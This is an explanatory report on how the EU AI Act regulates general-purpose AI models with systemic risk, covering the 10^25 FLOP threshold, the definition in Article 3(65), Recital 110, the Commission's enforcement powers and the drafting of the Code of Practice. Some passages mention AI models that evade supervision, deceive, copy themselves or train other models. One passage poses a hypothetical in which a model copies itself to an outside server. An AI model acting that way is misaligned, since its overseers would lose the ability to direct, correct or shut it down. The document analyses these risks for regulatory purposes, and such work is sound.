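During the trilogue, negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, which takes the range from the AI governance non-profit The Future Society. A threshold of 10^21 would have covered many research models, while one of 10^26 would have covered almost no model that companies had trained by then.

The presidency's draft of 28 November still had 10^26, so the tenfold cut came in the last days before the final session. The clause that sets the new figure contains no reason for it. A plausible explanation is that the negotiators wanted the threshold to cover GPT-4, which had prompted much of the debate. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the new threshold but below the old one. The lower figure also suited the draft's definition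 of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This explanation is inferred from the result, not from evidence of what the negotiators said to each other.

The 10^25 threshold caused confusion from the start. Agence Europe described it as a computing speed, but it is the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer with slower computers can reach it by training for longer.

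### What the word "systemic" covered

The definition of systemic risk changed along with the threshold, and the two late drafts differ from each other and from Article 28b.

| | Article 28b, June 2023 | Presidency draft, 28 November | Compromise, 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | Most capable models | Most capable models |
| Harms named | Health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy, the rule of law | Products, capital and services; society as a whole, including national security, public policy and public health | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
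| Conditions | Reasonably foreseeable | Specific to high-impact capabilities; potentially serious | Specific to high-impact capabilities; significant market impact through reach; actual or reasonably foreseeable effects; able to spread at scale along the value chain |

The November definition left out fundamental rights, but the December definition restored them. It did not restore the environment, democracy or the rule of law, although the December text added a duty to report energy consumption, and a recital mentioned democratic processes.

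The added conditions mattered more than the list. Article 28b would have required the developer of any foundation model to check whether it ranked women's CVs lower. The December definition limited the duty to the most capable models and to risks specific to their capabilities. Because bias is also common in small models, a company could argue that bias did not qualify. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* observes that smaller predecessors had already shown most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4. The new risk was that the model's interaction with other systems could create a way around its safeguards.

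Help with building weapons meets this test more easily, because it becomes more useful as a model becomes more capable. But the December definition also required a significant impact on the internal market through the model's "reach", and effects that could spread along the value chain. These conditions suit disinformation, which does harm by reaching many people, but fit awkwardly with a pathogen, because one group using one model might be enough to cause harm. The reference to the market is less surprising because the law rests mainly on the EU's power over trade.

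"Systemic" already had several meanings. In finance it describes a failure that spreads from one institution to others. Under the Digital Services Act it covers the effects of large platforms on society. A study of Russian disinformation that the Commission published in 2023 proposed a way to measure those effects, in which more dangerous content needs a smaller audience to pose a systemic risk. By that reasoning, a model with few users could pose a systemic risk if the danger were grave enough, which would help reconcile the reach condition with catastrophic harm.

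A recital in the December draft listed risks that each camp could cite. Rights organisations could point to discrimination, privacy and threats to human rights, and governments to critical infrastructure and public security. Catastrophic-risk organisations could cite chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, models "making copies of themselves", and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase comes close to describing loss of control. It repeats the wording of the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and other governments had signed at a British summit on AI safety in November. Much of the rest follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed days before the summit.

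The broad list let the negotiators agree on the category without ranking the dangers, but it also created legal uncertainty. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls the definitions tautological in structure because each of the main terms depends on the others, and expects developers to contest their classification more often as a result. The December text left it to the codes of practice to identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks", so the argument over which risks counted would continue there.

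### Catastrophic-risk organisations and the outcome

Catastrophic-risk organisations asked for much of what the December text contained. In a position paper for the trilogue, RCG, a Spanish-speaking group that works on global catastrophic risks, proposed a category of "frontier models" with particularly strict duties. Compute thresholds set by an AI Office would initially define the category, and open-source developers would not be exempt. The compromise included a compute threshold and an AI Office, and its open-source exemption did not cover models with systemic risk. RCG wanted the Office to be independent, but the negotiators placed it inside the Commission.

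Other groups had similar ideas for other reasons, so the resemblance does not establish influence. Open Future, whose July paper aimed to protect open-source and open-science projects, found that the Commission's October proposal resembled that paper. Stanford CRFM noted that by mid-November supporters of tiers included the open-source community, and that the US government and the Partnership on AI, which publishes guidance on deploying models, were using their own tiers. A category limited to the largest models could appeal both to small developers, because it spared them, and to organisations that feared catastrophe, because it allowed stricter rules for the companies whose models they feared.

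*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* makes a stronger claim, that the "Center for AI Governance" introduced the suggestion to regulate by compute. Its footnote cites only a paper on trends in training compute, which does not show who put the idea to the negotiators. The name may refer to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British research organisation where Anderljung worked. If so, *Frontier AI Regulation* and its 10^26 example would give the claim some support, but the link between that paper and the presidency's draft remains undocumented.

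## What the adopted law requires of models with systemic risk

The adopted text, Regulation 2024/1689, kept the two levels of the December 2023 compromise, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

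### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in a single sentence, and the outcome of a dispute could depend on any of its phrases.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Recital 111 describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. As in the December draft, this requirement may exclude ordinary bias. It also ties the definition to a standard that rises as models improve. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen in 2025 will be just as dangerous in 2028, but by then it may be far behind the most advanced models. The European Commission describes systemic risks as large-scale harms from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. The reference to equivalent impact leaves some room to include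 older models that are still dangerous.

The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". This condition excludes few catastrophic risks, since a pandemic or a long power failure would disrupt trade everywhere.

That impact can arise from the models' reach, "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". In the December draft the impact had to come through reach, but under the adopted wording a model with few users can pose a systemic risk if its foreseeable effects are grave enough.

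The effects can be on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". An effect on any one of these is enough, and they are not ranked, so this part of the definition covers both discrimination and mass death.

Finally, the definition covers only risks or effects "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The phrase fits a flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model. A company could argue that it does not fit an attack by one group using one product. The best answer is that the dangerous ability itself spreads, because every product built on the model may contain it. This reading is grammatically possible because "that" can refer to the risk as well as to the effects, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

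### Recital 110 and loss of control

The definition names no particular danger. Recital 110 supplies a long and mixed list, which opens with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then turns to dangers that "international approaches" had identified by 2024:

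- deliberate misuse, and accidental "issues of control" that concern a model's alignment with what people want
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including lower barriers to developing or acquiring weapons
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
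- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights
- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

The recital also lists factors that affect these risks, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the possibility of removing its safeguards.

The phrase about "issues of control" is the closest the Act comes to loss of control. Its articles on general-purpose models do not mention loss of control, weapons, self-replication or disinformation. Annex XI, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, uses the word "alignment", but only to mean a way of adapting a model that the provider has to describe.

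A recital creates no obligation, so the Commission could not fine a company for ignoring Recital 110. It would have to prove a breach of Article 55 by showing that loss of control was a systemic risk under Article 3(65) and that the company had failed to assess or mitigate it. Recital 110 would help show the first of these, because courts and authorities read the articles in the light of the recitals, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. The recital is good evidence that lawmakers meant the definition of systemic risk to include problems of control. It also weakens any claim that such problems were not "reasonably foreseeable", because lawmakers had described them in 2024.

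Rights organisations and catastrophic-risk organisations therefore face different legal difficulties. The binding text firmly covers discrimination because it names fundamental rights, but someone has to show that the particular discrimination is specific to the most advanced models. Loss of control meets that requirement more easily, because a model needs considerable ability to evade its operators, but it is difficult to connect to safety, public security or society as a whole when the harm has not yet happened. The Code of Practice later settled which risks its signatories must always assess.

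### Which models fall into the category

Only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

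Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also classify a model this way by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

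For such a decision, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used (or its cost, duration or energy consumption), and the kinds of input and output. They also include the model's autonomy and access to tools, its benchmark results, and its number of users. Under one of these criteria, a model with 10,000 business users, the figure from the November 2023 draft, is presumed to have a large impact through its reach. Carey (2025) objects in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the annex does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

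Article 52 keeps the December 2023 compromise's two-week notification duty and right to contest a classification. The two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Since companies reserve computing capacity in advance, they can usually tell before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments against classification, the duties for models with systemic risk apply. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

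### Calculating the threshold

A common approximation lets outsiders estimate whether a language model crosses the line:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text a model learns from. The factor of six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes a matching estimate for Meta's Llama 3 405B to the Austrian regulator RTR.

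Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^25. The main training run alone would need nearly 24 trillion tokens to reach it. But the legal count also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so another 3.7 × 10^24 operations of that kind would also bring the model to the threshold.

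The calculation clearly shows how much compute was used in training but, as Google objected in 2023, is a much weaker indicator of danger. It also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions, although using more of it can improve the answers. Recital 111 itself describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability.

The Commission must change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a mechanism for rebutting the classification. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to an update,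 according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the provision consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer companies. But some models would no longer be automatically presumed to pose systemic risk, even though their abilities were as dangerous as before, and the Commission would have to designate them individually to keep them under the systemic-risk rules.

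### Who counts as a provider

The Commission issued guidelines on these questions on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. According to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the Commission wanted to answer complaints about the regulatory burden and give companies more clarity.

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets these criteria but can do only a narrow set of tasks does not qualify. A model trained with less compute may still qualify if it is general enough.

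The provider is whoever places a model on the market under its own name, free or for payment, whether it developed the model itself or had a contractor do so. A developer that releases its model only as part of a product, such as a chatbot, is still the provider, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another firm builds the model into a product sold there, the second firm becomes the model's provider. Whether the Act covers models that a developer never releases is more contested, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may.

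According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts another company's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases. Under the guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. A small firm that fine-tunes the model to rank CVs will use far less. The firm is still the provider of a high-risk system, as under the 2021 proposal, but the large company that trained the model now has duties for the model itself.

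The guidelines bind nobody, and a court could read the Act differently. They do, however, indicate how the Commission intends to apply it.

### The four duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk.

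The provider must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which it must document. Several of the dangers in Recital 110 have no agreed standard test, so much depends on what counts as the state of the art.

**Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, from the development, release or use of the model. This means considering what anyone could do with the model and what might go wrong during its development, rather than starting from an intended purpose as the provider of a hiring tool does.

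**Incident reporting.** The provider must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model copied itself to an outside server and its developer deleted the copy before it did any harm, the event might not meet this definition, although it would be a serious warning that the developer could lose control of the model.

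The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This helps prevent misuse as well as protect trade secrets, because someone who steals the model's parameters can remove its safeguards and run it without supervision.

None of these duties sets a level of risk above which a provider may not release a model. The provider of a model with systemic risk needs no licence, outside conformity assessment or CE mark, whereas a provider of machinery or medical devices may need approval from an outside body before selling a product. The provider of the model judges whether it has mitigated the risks enough, and the Commission can review that judgement.

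### The legal effect of the Code

Article 55 of the 2024 text gives a "presumption of conformity" to providers that comply with European harmonised standards, the official technical specifications, but only so far as those standards cover the duty in question. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* describes the effect of standards in the same way. The Code of Practice does not give this presumption, although lawyers and companies often say it does. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. A company that uses neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

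A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, and the authority must show otherwise. Following the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission does not have to presume it. Article 56 originally also allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, though approval would not have made the code a harmonised standard.

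The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance, so a signatory that follows it is unlikely to face an early challenge. The Commission must also take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties, but must work out and defend its own method of meeting them.

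### The Commission's powers

National authorities supervise compliance with most of the Act. For general-purpose models, Article 88 gives this power to the Commission alone, which exercises it through the AI Office.

| Articles | What the authorities and others can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | The AI Office monitors providers. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. | A complaint has to give reasons. |
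| 90 | The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model. | The panel suspects a concrete risk at Union level, or that the model belongs in the upper category. |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information. | The request has to state its purpose and legal basis. |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to its interface or source code. | The information supplied is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk. |
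| 93 | The Commission can require mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. | To require mitigation of a systemic risk, it needs "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation. |
| 94 | Providers have procedural rights, including the right to be heard. | |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider. | The provider acted intentionally or negligently. |

The AI Office would normally question the provider first, then test the model, and only then order measures. Before ordering them, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

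People affected by a model are in a weaker position than companies that build on it. Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, and the authority can ask the Commission to act, but the complainant cannot directly obtain a decision about the model.

Fines for general-purpose providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters' report on the guidelines gave a range of up to 7% of turnover, but the maximum of 7% or €35 million applies to prohibited practices, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. Failing to assess whether a model helps people build weapons therefore carries a lower maximum fine than running a banned social-scoring system. For the most serious dangers, the power to take a model off the market is probably a stronger threat than a fine.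 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the two equal prominence in its account of the powers that began in August.

The Omnibus, the 2026 amending law, gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or a company in the same group, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office can now examine ChatGPT together with the OpenAI model it runs on. It does not have sole oversight when an unrelated company builds a system on OpenAI's model.

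### Does "systemic risk" create more uncertainty than it removes?

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the lawmakers did not know what harms these models might cause and built a legal category on that ignorance. The Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", and defines those by what the most advanced models can do. The compute threshold is a way to compare new models with past ones and does not identify the dangers the law is meant to prevent. That leaves the drafters of the Code and the developers to decide what those dangers are. Carey expects them to favour risks that they can measure technically, to the disadvantage of fundamental rights.

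He uses EU fishing rules to illustrate the danger of writing unsettled science into law. Lawmakers regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Experts later questioned the policy, because taking the largest fish removed those most likely to produce large offspring. An AI rule based on training compute could likewise outlast the scientific assumption behind it.

The criticism is less convincing on which models the Act covers. The developer of the 405-billion-parameter model can calculate before training whether the model will cross the threshold, which is more certainty than many legal tests offer. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the provider of one above it can contest the presumption, contrary to Carey's claim that the threshold treats smaller models as safe and covers larger ones whatever they can do.

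Carey's argument is stronger on what a provider must do once its model is covered. Two competent lawyers could read Article 55 and disagree about whether it requires any work on loss of control. A closed list of dangers would have prevented this disagreement, but it could have missed new dangers, as the 2021 list of high-risk uses missed general-purpose models. Carey's argument supports clearer criteria and closer public control over the Code more than it supports abandoning the category, and he does not conclude that the EU should leave these models unregulated.

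### Do model rules fit a product-safety law?

The Commission in 2021, and France, Germany and Italy in 2023, tied risk to how people use AI. On this view, the safety of a model, like that of steel, depends on what someone makes with it.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* likens a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into civilian or military craft. An engineer can learn a great deal about an engine before knowing which aircraft it will go into. EU chemicals law similarly requires manufacturers to register substances, and to assess those made in larger quantities, before every final use is known. It uses the tonnage made each year as a rough trigger, much as the AI Act uses compute.

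Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, defends the addition of model rules as evidence that the legislative process could adapt. He accepts that the use-based proposal had "a hole", but notes that his organisation and others pointed it out in August 2021, well before ChatGPT. The institute lobbied for the model rules, so Uuk is defending his own side's success. His chronology still counters the claim that the lawmakers merely panicked at a new product, but it does not show that they put the rules in the right kind of law.

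Risks that arise after a model leaves its developer are harder to address. Carey points out that a product built on a model with systemic risk may carry few duties under the Act if the product itself has no high-risk use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the problem particularly serious for AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. It argues that the Act assumes a system with clear limits and a fairly stable level of risk at release. An agent may get access to a company's email, bank account and servers months later, and the danger may come from that combination.

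Article 55 partly answers this objection because it requires the provider to consider risks from the model's use, and Recital 110 mentions tools and autonomy. But the provider may never see how a customer has connected the model. Carey acknowledges that extending the systemic-risk duties to every such customer would burden small firms and disperse responsibility, so the gap is hard to close.

Courts interpret unclear provisions partly by their purpose, so the Act's aims could affect how its rules are applied. The first recital of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), restates those aims as a better internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI, support for innovation, and strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Preventing catastrophe fits under safety but is not listed as a separate aim. In a dispute over a costly precaution against a rare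 danger, a provider could appeal to innovation just as the Commission could appeal to safety.

### Biology models outside the category

The Act's systemic-risk category may also omit some models that seem to belong there. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to develop vaccines, but the concern is that someone could also use it to design parts of a biological weapon.

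The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. The team judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They did not test these qualitative judgements in experiments. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Getting materials, having the laboratory skill and avoiding detection remain serious obstacles.

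Even if the danger is real, Article 55 probably does not apply to ESM3. The model performs many tasks within protein biology, but the Act does not make clear whether variety within one field amounts to "significant generality". Recital 98 supports a broad reading, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general. The Commission's guidelines support a narrower one, because their test is whether a model generates language. The Commission reasons that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. This is a sensible test of generality, but it does not measure how much harm a model can do.

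The result looks accidental, because Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider when it designates a model with systemic risk. However, the Commission can designate only models that are already general-purpose.

Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while also removing or loosening the language test. Parliament and Council could also amend the Act to cover dangerous models that are not general-purpose, or the EU could use its export controls and its planned biotechnology law.

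Changing the language test alone would achieve less than the paper suggests. The paper gives a training compute of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the published figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the smallest model also falls below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can download this version, whereas the company offers the larger ones through an interface with safety filters. To cover the smallest model, the Commission would have to depart from both of its rules of thumb, or lawmakers would have to extend the systemic-risk rules to models that are not general-purpose.

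## Drafting the Code of Practice and the dispute over which risks count, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act left it to codes of practice to identify particular systemic risks. The Code binds only the companies that sign it, but its list of risks would be the first detailed account of what Article 55 requires. The AI Office was uneasy about this. In the December 2024 draft, it noted that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, whether or not it signs. The Office added that the list might belong in its own guidelines instead, but the list stayed in the Code.

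The drafters published a first version on 14 November 2024, another on 19 December and a third in March 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the final text, which appeared ten weeks late, on 10 July. Providers' duties began about three weeks later.

### The drafters and the participants

The AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts to draft the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and gave them legal advice and organisational support. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Office chose them for expertise, experience, independence (including having no financial interests at stake), and diversity of gender and geography. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk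 assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance inside companies.

Most of the safety chapter's authors had expertise mainly in the governance of advanced AI. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, had signed the 2023 pause letter and chaired an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of that report, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the British government on AI. Schaake worked with Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist, and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper that suggested a compute threshold. Samwald researches medical AI.

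The group also had some experience with rights. Schaake had worked on digital freedoms as a Dutch member of the European Parliament, and Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair under Samwald alongside Alexander Zacherl, had studied bias in predictive policing. Still, a group with a different balance of expertise might have produced a different list.

Everyone else commented on the drafts. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The organisers received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 to a survey on the second.

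The survey on the first draft, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), closed two weeks after the draft appeared. It asked which risks the drafters should add to the list, and how they should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Respondents had 500 characters, roughly 80 words, for each answer about the risk list, but 2,000 for answers about transparency and copyright. They could also upload documents.

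Companies that develop models also took part through separate workshops. The AI Office held one before the first draft, according to the IoT Council's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, and the chairs led more later. Article 56 of the Act lets the AI Office invite model providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academia and other interested parties may "support the process". Governments and the Parliament had their own meetings with the chairs.

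### Four versions of the list

The drafts differed over which risks a signatory always had to assess and which it could leave aside. The November entries follow the Latham & Watkins summary and DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, which agree on the six main risks.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks on the main list | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control;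 cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
| Status of other risks | Providers could identify more, such as risks to public health | Signatories had to consider several groups of further risks | "Potential consideration" | Signatories must draw on a list of examples when they look for further risks |
| Discrimination | On the main list | On the main list | Optional | An example to consider |
| Other fundamental-rights risks | Large-scale privacy infringement as a possible addition | Privacy, surveillance and illegal content among the risks to consider | Optional, including privacy and freedom of expression | Examples to consider, including privacy and freedom of expression |
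| Loss of control | Separate entry | Renamed "loss of human oversight" | Original name restored | Separate entry with a new definition |
| Automated AI research | Separate entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control, and a listed source of risk |

Loss of control was therefore on the main list from the beginning. Automated AI research was at first a separate risk because, as Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI Code* explains, models that do it could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. In December the drafters made it part of "loss of human oversight", which also covered models that evade supervision or tend to "deceive". They went back to the name "loss of control" in March because participants had found it clearer.

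The definition of loss of control changed more than the name. The March draft covered an inability to control autonomous models that "may result in large-scale safety or security threats" or bring about other systemic risks. The final definition refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not specify what harm must follow. A company that signs the code accepts that loss of control is a systemic risk, so the AI Office does not have to prove this under Article 3(65) before any harm has occurred. The AI Office would still have to prove it against a company that has not signed.

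The discrimination entry in the December draft covered only large-scale illegal discrimination that arose from a model's own tendencies, and it excluded deliberate misuse. One of its examples was a model that passes discriminatory patterns to many products built on it. If dozens of firms built CV-screening tools on one model, and all of the tools ranked women lower, the model's developer would have had to assess the risk in the model itself. The entry came closer than anything in the 2021 proposal to what rights organisations wanted from rules on models.

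### The March draft and its critics

In March the drafters moved discrimination from the main list to a group of risks that signatories could consider when looking for further systemic risks. The group also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression and the environment, and from child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left room for additional risks "that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The drafters said they shortened the main list because they wanted it to contain only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed. Those laws were the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

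Later that month, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, and said the legislators had never intended this. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, raised the same objection. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the drafting process that month because it thought the Code did too little to protect access to reliable information.

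The lawmakers could speak with some authority about their intentions, but a court would give more weight to the text they adopted. That text gave them a reasonable case. Article 3(65) refers to fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination. In November 2024, IEU Monitoring (2024) published an explanation of the rules, apparently written by the Commission, that gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk, alongside chemical and biological weapons and problems of control.

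Large companies also objected, but for other reasons. In February 2025 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, publicly criticised the Code's copyright rules and its demands for outside testing, and Joel Kaplan of Meta argued that the draft went beyond the Act. Although the risk list was not their main complaint, a shorter one would reduce the work involved. The March draft required outside assessors to examine every systemic risk that a signatory identified, with some exceptions, and signatories had to try to quantify each risk on the main list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) observes that including rights risks on equal terms would have made costs harder for providers to predict.

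In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that the provider workshops had given the industry privileged access and helped it weaken the Code. The companies did get extra access, since the drafters listed the workshops as part of their process. But there was a good reason to hold them, because only the companies could explain how they test unreleased models, and rules written without that knowledge might have been unworkable.

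The effect of this access is harder to show. Between December and March the drafters made several changes that companies would have welcomed. They dropped the numerical performance indicators, gave companies until November 2025 to find outside assessors, and limited the publication of safety documents to cases where it was necessary to assess or reduce a risk. They also made some rules stricter, such as extending the period for which companies had to keep incident records from 12 to 36 months. The explanatory notes attribute many of these changes to unnamed "stakeholders", and the survey answers were confidential, so outsiders cannot check who asked for discrimination to be removed from the list of risks.

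The four specified risks in the final Code closely match the categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks from December 2023. Under it, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The similarity could mean that industry practice influenced the drafters, or that OpenAI and the drafters relied on the same safety research. In December 2024 the drafters had openly used existing practice as a criterion, asking whether providers, scientists or others had shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed.

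That criterion does not explain why discrimination disappeared, since researchers had been measuring bias in language models for years. Its disappearance also counts against Carey's expectation that drafters would favour risks they could measure technically. Loss of control is much harder to test for than bias in ranking CVs, yet it stayed on the list in every draft. The drafters seem to have given more weight to severity and to whether a danger grows as models become more capable.

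### Does Article 3(65) exclude discrimination?

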